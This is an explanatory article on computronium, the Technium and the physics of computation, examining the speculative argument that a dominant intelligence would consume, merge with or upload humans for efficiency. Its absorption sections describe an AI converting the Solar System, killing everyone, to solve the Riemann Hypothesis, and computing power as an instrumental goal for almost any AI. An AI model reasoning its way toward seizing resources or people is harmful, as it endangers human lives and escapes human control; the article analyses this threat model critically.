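# Computronium, the Technium, and the argument that a dominant intelligence would absorb humans for efficiency

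## What computronium, the Technium and absorption mean

Computronium is matter arranged to be the best possible computer for its amount, and nobody has made any. The Technium is the writer Kevin Kelly's word for the whole interconnected system of technology, including institutions and culture. He sees this system as evolving by its own tendencies. If he is right to treat it as a single thing, it already surrounds everybody.

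Computronium and the Technium both come up in speculation about where intelligence is heading. One argument in that speculation is roughly that a dominant intelligence, meaning an agent or system that no rival can stop from using the resources within its reach, would turn people and their surroundings into something that computes better. Thinking takes matter and energy, the argument goes, and human bodies and the planet that keeps them alive compute rather little for their weight, so the intelligence could get more of whatever it wants by converting them. The argument depends on quantities that nobody has worked out. Neither the definition of computronium nor Kelly's definition of the Technium contains this argument, though it is easy to read it into both.

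### The word computronium

The word *computronium* dates to at least 1990, though reference works usually date it to 1991 and credit two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus. Wiktionary derives it from "computer" and "neutronium" (a hypothetical matter made of neutrons), and its earliest quotation comes from *Computronium*, an article by the journalist Ivan Amato in Science News on February 17, 1990. Amato reported that Toffoli thought of a machine called CAM-8 as computronium, a flexible "element" that could mimic every other element and particle, real or imagined.

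The machine was still unfinished, so the name first referred to a design, which used ordinary memory chips and logic wired in an unusual way. Toffoli's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) dates the contract for the machine's final design and construction to 1989 and the first working units to 1992.

CAM-8 is a machine for running cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each hold a few bits. At each tick, every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on what is nearby. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, describes each tick as two steps. First the machine shifts whole layers of bits across the grid, each layer in its own direction. Then it looks up the new combination of bits at each site in a table and replaces it with the table's entry. To imitate a fluid, a programmer lets each bit stand for a particle moving in a certain direction and writes a table of collisions. Any single site looks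 like noise, but averages over thousands of sites behave like a flowing liquid, and Margolus's prototype produced the swirls that form behind a flat plate in a current. Toffoli's "element" was an imitator in the sense that the same hardware can imitate a different material with a different table, such as a fluid circulating between a hot plate and a cold one.

It was also fast for its price. The eight-module prototype had 64 megabytes of memory and a 25-megahertz clock, about the same as a low-end workstation of the time, and Margolus claimed that it roughly matched any existing supercomputer on large problems of this kind.

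In 1991 Toffoli and Margolus published "Programmable Matter" in the journal *Physica D*, and that August Amato covered the subject in *Science* in "Speculating in Precious Computronium". The usual date presumably comes from these two articles. Chen (2021), writing for the American Physical Society, also credits Toffoli and Margolus with coining the phrase "programmable matter" in 1991, though Toffoli's list of lectures includes a talk with that title at Argonne National Laboratory in 1990. The phrase has since changed meaning, and Chen reports that it now covers materials that change their own shape, stretchiness or electrical behavior on cue, such as a sheet that folds itself into a small robot, carries a load and dissolves in acetone. *Programmable matter kicks off* (Ball, 2014) describes a more extravagant version, a car whose body a designer reshapes and recolors by waving a hand, and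 calls it little more than a fantasy at present.

The meaning of "computronium" shifted from imitating things to computing as much as possible, beginning with Margolus himself. In a 1992 chapter quoted by Wiktionary, he described building ever smaller computers as refining the computing power already present in the laws of physics, and asked, "Can we achieve 100% pure 'Computronium'?" His paper on CAM-8 links the two meanings. Physical influences pass from one place to the next, as they do in a cellular automaton, so a small region of the machine can represent a small region of the simulated space, with neighboring regions kept next to each other. Margolus held that only machines with this local layout can reach the greatest density of computation that physics allows. On that view, the best imitator of matter and the densest computer are much the same object, so people could use one word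 for both without noticing the change in meaning.

By the late 1990s the second meaning had spread beyond physics to the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology) who argued on a mailing list. In November 1998 a member asked Eugene Leitl (1998) where he had found the word he was using for "optimized computational matters". Leitl answered with a passage from a forthcoming paper by Margolus, *Crystalline Computation* (1998). Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be crystals of identical computing elements, because identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. Any irregularity that a problem needed would go into the program. With elements the size of molecules, he wrote, a small chunk of "this computronium" would have more memory and processing power than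 all the computers then in the world combined.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, gave an early statement of the modern definition in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to build benevolent artificial intelligence. He defined computronium as matter transformed from its natural state into "an optimized, maximally efficient computer", and said that what qualifies depends on the technology one assumes. He thought that a nanocomputer with sliding molecular rods for switches was probably too primitive, since each part would use hundreds or thousands of atoms. A grid that used every atom in the computation would come closer to the definition. In a mailing-list post that December, he tightened the wording to "the maximum physically achievable efficiency" (Yudkowsky, 2001).

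CAM-8 had a clock speed and a circuit diagram, and even Margolus's crystal had a recognizable architecture. The glossary entry gives no such details. It defines computronium as whatever ranks as most efficient, but gives no scale for measuring efficiency. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, uses the word in this later sense when he forecasts a universe full of intelligence, and so does nearly everyone who worries about absorption.

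### The Technium

Kevin Kelly (2007), in *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life*, describes the Technium as all technology taken as a whole system. He compares single technologies to species and the Technium to the ecosystem they form. He says this system has its own tendencies, partly cultural and partly built into the physics of technology, and suggests treating it as a seventh kingdom of life beside the six that biologists recognize.

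That makes the Technium an awkward candidate for the dominant intelligence in the absorption argument. Kelly describes a web of many interacting agents, each with its own biases, and an ecosystem can have a direction that no one in it chose. Anyone who argues that the Technium would absorb people for efficiency has to explain what in that web would make the choice, or why no choice is needed.

### Efficiency, and what it leaves blank

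A bit is the smallest unit of information, a single choice between two possibilities such as 0 and 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit or combining two bits into one. A joule is a unit of energy, about the amount needed to lift a small apple one meter. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second.

Computation depends on energy and matter because it is a physical process, whether it happens in electronics, on an abacus or in a brain, as the physicists Bennett and Landauer (1985) explain in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*. They therefore ask how much energy a computation takes, how long it lasts and how large the device has to be. In *Physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (1999) ties the maximum speed of a device to its energy, and the maximum amount of information it can handle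 to the number of independent ways in which its parts can vary.

Efficiency is useful output per unit of some resource, so the term has no meaning until both the output and the resource are specified. Suppose two machines weigh a kilogram each. The first performs a trillion operations per second on 10 watts, and the second performs ten trillion on 1,000 watts. The second is ten times more efficient per kilogram, but the first is ten times more efficient per joule, with 100 billion operations against 10 billion. An owner short of energy should therefore want the first machine, and an owner short of material should want the second.

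The same goes for output, as CAM-8 shows. The prototype made about 3 billion site updates per second with one bit at each site of the grid, and about 200 million with sixteen bits at each site. The machine was therefore fifteen times slower at the second job when counted in sites, but slightly faster when counted in bits, at 3.2 billion per second. The hardware was the same in both cases, and it would be odd to insist that either count is the true one.

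Suzanne Gildert, a physicist, took this further in a 2011 blog post that Futurismic quotes. She pointed out that atoms already compute their own behavior, and do so very efficiently, so in a way all matter is already computronium. But people would like it to compute something else, such as the chance that a certain stock will go up next week. I-beams, oceans and human beings all pass Gildert's test, and human beings are the case at issue here. A human body is excellent at computing what it will do next, but probably a very poor way to factor large numbers.

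The standard definition of computronium, "the best possible computer for a given amount of matter", is incomplete because it doesn't specify what should be computed. Writers differ widely on this. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI that makes computronium to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. Somebody else might want proofs of theorems or weather forecasts. The ideal arrangement of atoms for one of these need not be ideal for the others, so a dominant intelligence would have to decide what it wanted computed before it could judge the most efficient use of any matter, including human bodies.

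### Three ways to absorb a person

Absorption means taking humans into a larger computing system, whether by consuming them, merging with them or uploading their minds. Writers who warn of absorption, or look forward to it, do not always make clear which they mean.

In consumption, the system uses human bodies or the human habitat as material. In the usual example, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and the AI turns the entire Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. The AI acts without malice and need not want human atoms in particular, since taking the ground and the sunlight would be enough. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky gives this scenario to an imaginary skeptic and is not predicting it himself at that point in the book. He replies that the story appalls people because they can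 all see immediately that the outcome is unfriendly, and that an AI that fully understood the judgment behind that reaction might not need crude safeguards against it.

Merger joins living brains to machines through brain-computer interfaces, which Yudkowsky's glossary describes as the direct readout and manipulation of neurons. For example, an engineer might have an implant that sends her hard problems to a distant data center and returns the answers as something like hunches. The data center would also send her brain small pieces of other people's problems. After some years, most of what she calls her thinking would take place outside her skull, and her brain would still be alive and working, but as a component of the combined system.

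Uploading means running a person's mind as software on a computer after scanning the brain. A character in the first chapter of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is all for it: once uploading works, he argues, people could turn all the "dumb matter" within reach into computronium and use it to process their own thoughts. Here the humans are the customers. The rock gets absorbed and, if all goes well, the people move in. (Whether the software is the same person as the one who lay down in the scanner is a separate matter, and a hard one.)

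An efficiency argument for one form of absorption can count against another. If a human brain does something well enough to be worth wiring into a network, breaking it up for its atoms is wasteful. If a scan captures everything of value in a person, the body becomes spare material once the scan is complete, and uploading starts to look like the first stage of consumption. If brains are worth neither keeping nor copying, only consumption is left, and its appeal depends on how useful a body is as raw material. The forms also differ in whether people would consent. People might choose a merger or an upload, perhaps eagerly, but nobody would volunteer for the Riemann case. Dominance matters because a dominant intelligence would not need their consent.

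Joshua Fox argues in *Computronium*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, that the Riemann case generalizes beyond AIs whose only goal is calculation. Computing power is a natural instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with many other aims, so an AI with almost any aim, friendly to humans or not, might find computronium worth making. Fox attaches two conditions. More computing power must improve the AI's chances of achieving its goal, and the matter, time and effort required must not serve that goal better in some other use. Fox also mentions a school of thought, with the AI researcher Hugo de Garis as his example, that values intelligence for its own sake and might welcome the conversion of all matter into computronium.

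Being dominant does not help an intelligence meet Fox's two conditions. Even if nobody can stop it, its matter and energy are finite, and some uses of them are better than others. People are a very small and rather unusual part of what it could use. The question is whether efficiency gives it a reason to absorb them.

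## How much computation matter and energy allow

Even an intelligence that nobody can stop has limited matter and energy, and physicists have worked out upper limits on how much computing a given amount of each could do. The limits concern speed, memory and heat, and they are easy to confuse because all three involve energy. The speed limit depends on the energy a computer contains while it runs, while the heat limit concerns the energy it uses up and has to get rid of. These two amounts can differ enormously.

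### Speed

A computer works by passing from one state to another, and a change counts as a step only if the new state is fully distinguishable from the old one. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a quantum system with average energy E needs at least h/4E seconds to make such a change. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is measured in joules above the lowest energy the system can have. The system can therefore take at most 4E/h steps per second, which physicists usually write as 2E/πħ, where ħ is h/2π.

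The reason is that in quantum mechanics, each part of a state that has a definite energy behaves like a clock hand turning at a speed proportional to that energy. An equal combination of a part with no energy and a part with energy 2E has an average energy of E. The zero-energy hand stands still while the other turns, completing half a turn in a time h/4E. The combination is then as different from its starting state as a 1 is from a 0. After another h/4E, it returns to its starting state.

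Earlier versions of the limit depended on the spread in a system's energy, which can be arbitrarily large even when the average energy is modest. Margolus and Levitin based their limit on the average instead. They also showed that a system can change state fastest when it alternates between two states. A system that passes through a long series of new states can change at most half as fast, so each extra joule of energy adds at most about 3×10³³ operations per second.

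Splitting the energy among many processors does not change the total number of operations per second. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that if a thousand logic gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a thousand times slower.

According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers already reach the limit if one counts only the energy of the interactions that drive their gates. Ordinary electronics falls far short because each gate moves millions of electrons. Biology also falls short, except for the capture of light in photosynthesis, which can reach the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the narrow class of states that reach the limit exactly. A system with some noise in every state available to it never does.

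Strictly, 2E/πħ limits how fast a system can pass through distinct states, which can differ from how fast it can compute. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, describes a quantum computer that carries out any number of gates in about the time it would take to flip a single bit. At any moment the machine is in a broad superposition of many successive stages of the calculation, and this superposition moves as a wave from start to finish. Idle steps at both ends ensure that the wave starts moving before the real work begins and stops after it is over. However long the calculation, the machine passes through only about three fully distinct states.

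To run ever faster on a fixed amount of energy, the machine would need ever stronger interactions between its parts, and Jordan left open whether such a machine could tolerate noise. He concluded that energy alone does not limit computing speed, and that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts this conclusion. If each atom in a solid holds a bit and neighboring atoms have to exchange signals at every step, the machine cannot take much more than 10¹⁸ steps per second, whatever its energy, because light takes a little under 10⁻¹⁸ seconds to travel between them.

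### Memory

A system with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. Ten switches, for example, have 1,024 possible settings and can store ten bits. Entropy in physics is also a logarithmic measure of the number of states available to a system, so a system's maximum entropy determines how much information it can store at most.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found an upper limit on that entropy. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and E includes the energy of the system's mass, mc². For one kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this limit, called the Bekenstein bound, is about 1.6×10⁴² bits. A one-terabyte drive holds 8×10¹² bits.

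The bound rises with both size and energy, so shrinking a computer to speed up its internal messages also reduces the maximum memory it can have. Black holes reach the bound exactly, according to the standard formula for their entropy, but ordinary matter stays far below it.

### Heat

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing a bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules per bit at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times lower.

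Erasing a bit releases heat because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. An eraser resets a bit to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1, so the memory no longer shows which it was. That information must still exist somewhere outside the memory. It ends up in the jostling of nearby molecules, where nobody can read it, and the heat carries this extra disorder.

Any operation whose output does not reveal its input must also release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. The logical AND gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 leaves three possible pairs of inputs. NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information and need not release any heat. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least k_B T ln 2, but this turned out to be false.

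A computer that holds a joule of energy without losing it could in principle take 3×10³³ steps per second indefinitely. If it instead used that joule to erase bits at room temperature, it could erase about 3.5×10²⁰ of them before the energy was used up.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-liter computer, which he called the ultimate laptop. He also considered a one-kilogram black hole and a kilogram of ordinary solid matter.

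| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits stored | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ultimate laptop | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 2×10³¹ | about 10¹⁹ |
| a black hole | 5.4×10⁵⁰ | 4×10¹⁶ | about 10³⁴ |
| ordinary solid matter | about 10⁴⁰ | about 10²⁵ | about 10¹⁵ |

Lloyd calculates the speed of the ultimate laptop by putting its whole mass-energy into the formula 2E/πħ. One kilogram is equivalent to 9×10¹⁶ joules, about what a 21-megaton hydrogen bomb releases, and Lloyd assumes that all of it drives logic gates.

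Lloyd estimated the memory by imagining all the computer's matter turned into light, as disordered as its energy permits, and counting the available states. This gives 2.13×10³¹ bits, some 75 billion times fewer than the Bekenstein bound allows. He expected that including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly. The temperature would be 590 million kelvins, nearly forty times that of the Sun's center, and Lloyd compares the result to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang".

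Such a machine would suit only problems that its parts could work on almost independently, because each bit could flip about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the liter. It would also have to correct its errors. Each correction erases a bit, even if the program itself erases nothing, and the laptop's surface can radiate away only so many erased bits per second. Lloyd finds that it would overheat unless it made fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, energy would have to flow through it at 4×10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the entire output of the Sun. At that rate, an amount of energy equal to its own mass-energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond.

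Compressing the kilogram shortens the distance between its parts until it becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5×10⁻²⁷ meters, more than 500 billion times smaller than a proton. The computing speed stays the same because the energy does, but the memory shrinks to about 4.8 petabytes, which a few hundred ordinary hard drives could hold. A signal can travel around the hole in about the time one bit takes to flip, so all the bits can communicate and the computer can work through a problem one step after another. However, a one-kilogram black hole evaporates in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most some 10³² operations. Lloyd also has to assume that somebody could prepare the hole to run a program and read the answer from the radiation it gives off. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they do not have, to know whether that is possible.

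These figures are upper limits and can't serve as a design for a real machine. The speed formula depends only on the kilogram's energy, so it gives the same answer for a computer as for a bag of sand. It also assumes perfect control over everything inside. In a real machine, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computation, and a device that released it would explode. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* therefore treats the laptop as a hypothetical limiting case.

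Lloyd notes that the small quantum computers of his day, which stored bits on the spins of atomic nuclei, already flipped those bits as fast as the energy involved allowed. They were still slow because a nuclear spin in a magnetic field has very little energy.

The figure for ordinary matter is more useful because a solid is stable. A kilogram contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the usual electric and magnetic forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, each bit could change about 10¹⁵ times per second. The total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second, which is about 50 billion times fewer than the ultimate laptop could perform but 10³⁰ times more than the 10¹⁰ that Lloyd attributes to laptops of around 2000.

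This is not a design either. Getting data in and out would be a problem, since reading 10²³ bits one at a time, at a trillion per second, would take over 3,000 years. Heat would be a bigger problem. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations erased a bit at 300 K, the kilogram would give off 2.9×10¹⁹ watts, about 160 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### What the Sun could erase

The Sun puts out 3.8×10²⁶ watts. The Landauer limit would allow this power to erase up to 1.3×10⁴⁷ bits per second at 300 K, or 1.3×10⁴⁹ at 3 K.

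How much hardware would that take? At 300 K, and at the rate Lloyd gives for ordinary matter, about 13,000 tonnes, which is no more than a large ship. Anyone who captured the whole output of the Sun and erased a bit at every step would run out of energy after a shipload of computer. Lloyd's rate is itself a ceiling, of course. But suppose that real hardware were a trillion times slower per kilogram. It would then take 1.3×10¹⁹ kilograms to use up the Sun's output, which is around half a percent of the mass of the asteroid belt. For computing of this kind energy is the scarce resource, and matter is plentiful. (Memory is different, since each stored bit needs some piece of matter to hold it however little power there is.)

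A computer running at 3 K could in principle do a hundred times more computation with the same sunlight than one at 300 K, but it would need a much larger surface to shed its waste heat. The heat has to leave as radiation, and the power radiated from each square meter is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (Wright, 2023) applies this to a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of machinery that surrounds a star and catches its light. In the paper's model, the sphere's size determines its temperature. A sphere needs a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to shed the Sun's output at 300 K.

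At 3 K the same calculation gives a radius 10,000 times larger, about a quarter of a light-year. But space is filled with background radiation at 2.7 K, so a 3 K surface absorbs about two-thirds as much energy as it emits. Allowing for this increases the radius to almost half a light-year. Wright estimates that a shell one centimeter thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly the mass of the Earth. Spread over the 3 K sphere, the same mass would make a film thinner than an atom. Matter therefore does become scarce if the computer must run very cold, but the shortage is of material for the radiator, and there is still plenty for computing.

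Wright's formula for the number of erasures per second is (4/3) × L/(k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T/T*), where L is the star's power, T is the temperature of the sphere and T* is the temperature of the star's surface. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than heat conducted at the same temperature. The last factor accounts for the entropy of the incoming starlight. For the Sun and a sphere at 300 K, the result is 1.7×10⁴⁷, slightly more than L/(k_B T ln 2) alone gives.

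The temperature of the sphere falls only with the square root of its radius, so doubling the computing takes roughly four times the radius and sixteen times the surface. In an earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright observed that computing favors larger and colder spheres than other activities do, though with strongly diminishing returns. In his 2023 analysis, he found that a builder with limited mass should generally make the sphere very small and hot, whereas the Landauer limit alone would suggest a large, cold one.

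### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasure, so it would not apply to a computer that never erased anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that any calculation can run this way. The computer keeps every intermediate result and copies the answer into blank memory. Then it runs the calculation in reverse, which undoes the intermediate results one by one and returns the machine to its starting state. Lloyd describes each gate as drawing energy from a battery and returning it afterward.

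Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli independently discovered reversible computing. The Toffoli gate, named after the same Toffoli who called his machine computronium, shows how reversible computing avoids losing information. The gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it comes out as the AND of the other two. Because those two also come out, the inputs can be recovered, and a second pass through the gate restores all three original bits.

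Reversible computing requires extra memory and time. The simplest form of Bennett's method stores every intermediate result until the reverse run clears them, and it takes about twice as many steps. The answer also needs blank memory, and a computer that has run out must erase old data to make more, which uses at least the energy set by Landauer's limit.

Correcting errors takes more energy than this. Heat and stray disturbances flip bits at random, and to correct a flipped bit the computer has to erase the record of the error. If ε bits flip per second, correcting them releases at least ε k_B T ln 2 joules of heat per second. Even with fully reversible logic, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would have to shed 2.9 billion watts at 300 K if it made one error in every ten billion operations. That is about the output of three large nuclear reactors. With a million times fewer errors, it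 would shed 2.9 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle draws. The benefit of reversible logic therefore depends on how reliable the parts are.

Faster computation also wastes more energy per operation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that in the most physically realistic models of computation, something like friction acts on a machine that has to move forward at a finite rate. The friction per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes, so gates that run half as fast waste half as much energy on each step. But slower operations allow more time for errors, and correcting those errors also uses energy. If an operation takes a time t, the total energy used per operation has the form a/t + bt, where a stands for friction and b for error correction. The total is lowest when t equals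 √(a/b), where friction and error correction use equal amounts of energy.

With reversible computers, more matter saves energy. An owner with twice the hardware can run all of it at half speed, get the same amount of computing per second, and lose half as much energy to friction. This works at least until the machines are so slow that errors waste more energy than friction does. A shipload of hardware that erases information at every step could use up the Sun's output, but an owner of reversible computers would have a use for much more hardware.

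### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, and the universe is cooling, an efficient civilization might do best to delay its computing. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, develop this idea as an answer to the Fermi question of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilizations. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals, is that old civilizations may have spread widely, gathered resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder.

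The background radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K, and the expansion of the universe cools it exponentially towards a minimum temperature. Krauss and Starkman explain in *Universal Limits on Computation* that in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, objects far enough away recede faster than light. The boundary beyond which this happens gives off a faint radiation of its own, and nothing can stay colder than that radiation without constantly using energy. Sandberg and colleagues put this minimum temperature at 2.67×10⁻³⁰ K and expect the background to reach it in about 1.4 trillion years.

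They estimate that waiting until then would let each joule erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By that estimate, the mass-energy of the Earth, used at the end, would power more computing than all the matter in the observable universe would if it were used now. The total would still be finite. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a single observer could never gather more than about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules, which at the final temperature is enough to process 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future.

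Sandberg and colleagues also say that much of the gain would be out of reach in practice, because computing heats the civilization that does it. A civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, running on a total of one watt, would stay at about 3×10⁻¹¹ K, far above the final background temperature. If it got close to 10⁻³⁰ K, it would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from each erased bit. They consider 10⁻⁸ K more realistic, since below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat cause most of the errors, and the background will cool to that level in around 270 billion years. A supercluster's worth of matter would then allow 10⁹³ bit erasures, compared with 10¹¹⁵ in the coldest case. By the Landauer formula, the same energy could erase some 300 million times as many bits at 10⁻⁸ K as at today's temperature, which is a large gain but far less than a factor of 10³⁰.

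Such a civilization would resemble a frugal dominant intelligence, since it would need to have no rivals and be able to keep to a plan for hundreds of billions of years. It could let the stars burn in the meantime, because a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass over its life. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to post automated guards to prevent anything from using up the resources early, for instance by forbidding younger civilizations to launch self-replicating probes.

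Bennett and his co-authors, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel, wrote their comment to dispute the thermodynamics. In their view, erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's entropy and the most it could have with the same energy. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky. They argue that the case for waiting rests on an unstated assumption that the entropy from erased bits can go only into the background radiation. That would be true if a civilization's stores could supply energy but could not absorb any entropy. Real matter can absorb a great deal, because the present universe is full of things that are hotter or colder than their neighbors.

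An ideal heat engine running between a liter of water at 80 °C and another at 20 °C can power a device that erases bits and transfers their entropy to the cooler water. By the time both liters reach 50 °C, the device has erased about 3.8×10²⁴ bits. The temperature of the surrounding universe doesn't affect this number, because no heat has gone into space.

Erasing bits this way still leaves the possibility of more erasures later. The energy remains in the lukewarm water, and a civilization that kept the water well insulated could use the temperature difference between it and a much colder sky in the distant future. Waiting does help with this last step. A store with heat capacity C and temperature T_R, working against a sky at temperature T, allows C/(k_B ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) erasures, a number that grows without limit as T falls. A civilization that instead used each small drop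 in temperature as it came would get almost nothing after the first round, because the yield of each round shrinks with the square of the drop.

Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting could eventually make sense, but only for a civilization that already controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Even then, the civilization could postpone waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in an insulated box and using it as another store.

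The reply looks right on the central point, since the Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to dump entropy at a given temperature, and nobody has to dump it into the background radiation. Anders Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized the argument fairly, although the detailed model they criticize is their own reconstruction. Both sides also treat the background radiation as an unlimited heat sink. Bennett and colleagues concede that if it is not, both their rebuttal and the original argument could fail.

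The reply also changes what an efficient intelligence would have reason to do now. Sandberg's civilization gathers its resources and then becomes dormant. Bennett and colleagues argue that negentropy is permanently lost wherever hot and cold mix uncontrolled. They add that a cooling sky makes even inert matter at a uniform temperature worth seizing, which strengthens the case for expanding as far as possible. An intelligence that took this seriously would want to stop such waste, including sunlight falling on bare ground, long before it needed the matter for computers.

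## How matter could be arranged to compute

An intelligence that wanted to use the sunlight falling on bare ground would need hardware to put there. The limits on speed, memory and heat apply to every computer, but they don't specify how to build one. Proposed designs range from crystals of molecule-sized parts to shells of machinery around a star. All of them exist only on paper or in simulation, and the larger ones mostly address how to get rid of heat.

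### Crystals of identical elements

Margolus's crystal would run cellular automata, as CAM-8 did. A programmer would load the crystal with a pattern of bits that contains both the data and the layout of the circuit the problem needs.

One of the simplest rules in *Crystalline Computation* uses a grid colored like a checkerboard, with one bit on each square. At each step the machine holds the white squares fixed and checks the four neighbors of every black square. The bit on a black square flips only if exactly two of its neighbors are 1. At the next step the colors swap roles. Since a square's neighbors do not change while it is updated, repeating a step flips the same bits back, so the machine can run backward from any state to the one it started in. This rule imitates a magnetic material. Margolus says a rule need not be very complicated to imitate any logic circuit.

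No step erases anything, so the cells could in principle work without friction, and a solid block of them would avoid the heat problem of an ordinary three-dimensional chip. Correcting errors would still produce heat, which would have to travel through the crystal to the surface. Margolus did not expect these machines to be quantum computers, because keeping a large superposition intact is so difficult that he thought it would be worthwhile only for very specialized jobs. He did not settle what the cells would be made of.

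### Molecular machinery

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed computers made of diamond-like rods, a few atoms thick, that slide in channels. Each rod's position represents a bit. Knobs on each rod either block a crossing rod or let it pass, depending on which way their own rod has moved. A drive mechanism supplies energy by pulling on the rods in turn, and the energy leaves as heat from friction.

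Rods are slow compared with electrons, since a push travels along a rod at the speed of sound, about 17 kilometers per second in diamond. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, puts the switching time at around a nanosecond. Their advantage is density. Drexler estimated that a molecular memory would need about ten atoms per bit, which is about 5×10²¹ bits per cubic centimeter.

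Packing logic this densely also makes it hard to cool. Drexler calculated that his logic, running at a billion cycles per second, would give off about 10¹² watts per cubic meter, more than any possible cooling system could remove. Robert Bradbury, a programmer who argued about such designs on the Extropian mailing list, concluded in *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999) that nobody can build a cubic meter of computronium that runs for very long. Even a one-centimeter cube would need coolant moving at close to the speed of sound. Pumping harder makes the flow turbulent, which wastes power. Thicker pipe walls would withstand the pressure, but they would conduct heat more slowly and push the processors farther apart.

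A later design by Ralph Merkle and colleagues avoids sliding parts. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (2018) shows that stiff links and rotating joints are enough for a complete computer, including its memory. The basic unit is a "lock", shaped so that only one of its bars can move at a time, and which bar moves represents the bit. In the molecular version, a joint can be a single chemical bond that turns with almost no drag. According to *Back to the Future* (2018), a survey of reversible computing, Merkle's group calculated that a reversible logic gate of this kind would lose 3.9×10⁻²⁶ joules per operation, 74,000 times less than the Landauer limit for erasing a bit at room temperature.

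Nobody has built one, so the figure depends on simulated friction in single parts. In *Simulation of reversible molecular mechanical logic gates and circuits*, Seet, Ouldridge and Doye (2022) simulated molecular gates jostled by heat and found that isolated gates can lose almost no energy. Connecting the gates into circuits was harder. The largest working circuit, a half-adder that adds two single bits, needed several external controls and components to boost the signal.

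### Size, delay and heat

Sandberg's paper examines what happens as a computer grows. A larger computer holds more parts, but messages take longer to cross it. It is also harder to cool, because its volume, where heat is produced, grows faster than the surface that sheds it.

He measures the delay with a ratio, S = length / (signal speed × cycle time), which is roughly the number of cycles that pass while a message crosses the machine. For a human brain, S is about 1, because neurons are about as slow as the connections between them. For a 1990s microprocessor, it was 0.01 or less.

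A spherical computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometers would be slightly smaller than the Earth. Light travels 300,000 kilometers per second, so a message would take 12,000/300,000 = 0.04 seconds to cross it. If every part had to receive a signal from every other part before the next cycle began, the whole machine could run at only 25 cycles per second. A processor inside it running at a billion cycles per second would complete 40 million cycles while one message crossed. For the whole machine to stay synchronized at the processor's speed, its radius could be no more than about 15 centimeters.

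A planet-sized computer is possible, but it would have to work more like the Internet than like a chip, with small, fast units grouped into larger, slower ones. Sandberg thinks a mind could be organized this way, as the human mind partly is. Low-level systems in the brain react quickly, and slower ones are used when needed. A mind that thought at human speed could spread over about 30,000 kilometers before signal delays slowed it down, while one that thought a million times faster would have to fit within about 30 meters.

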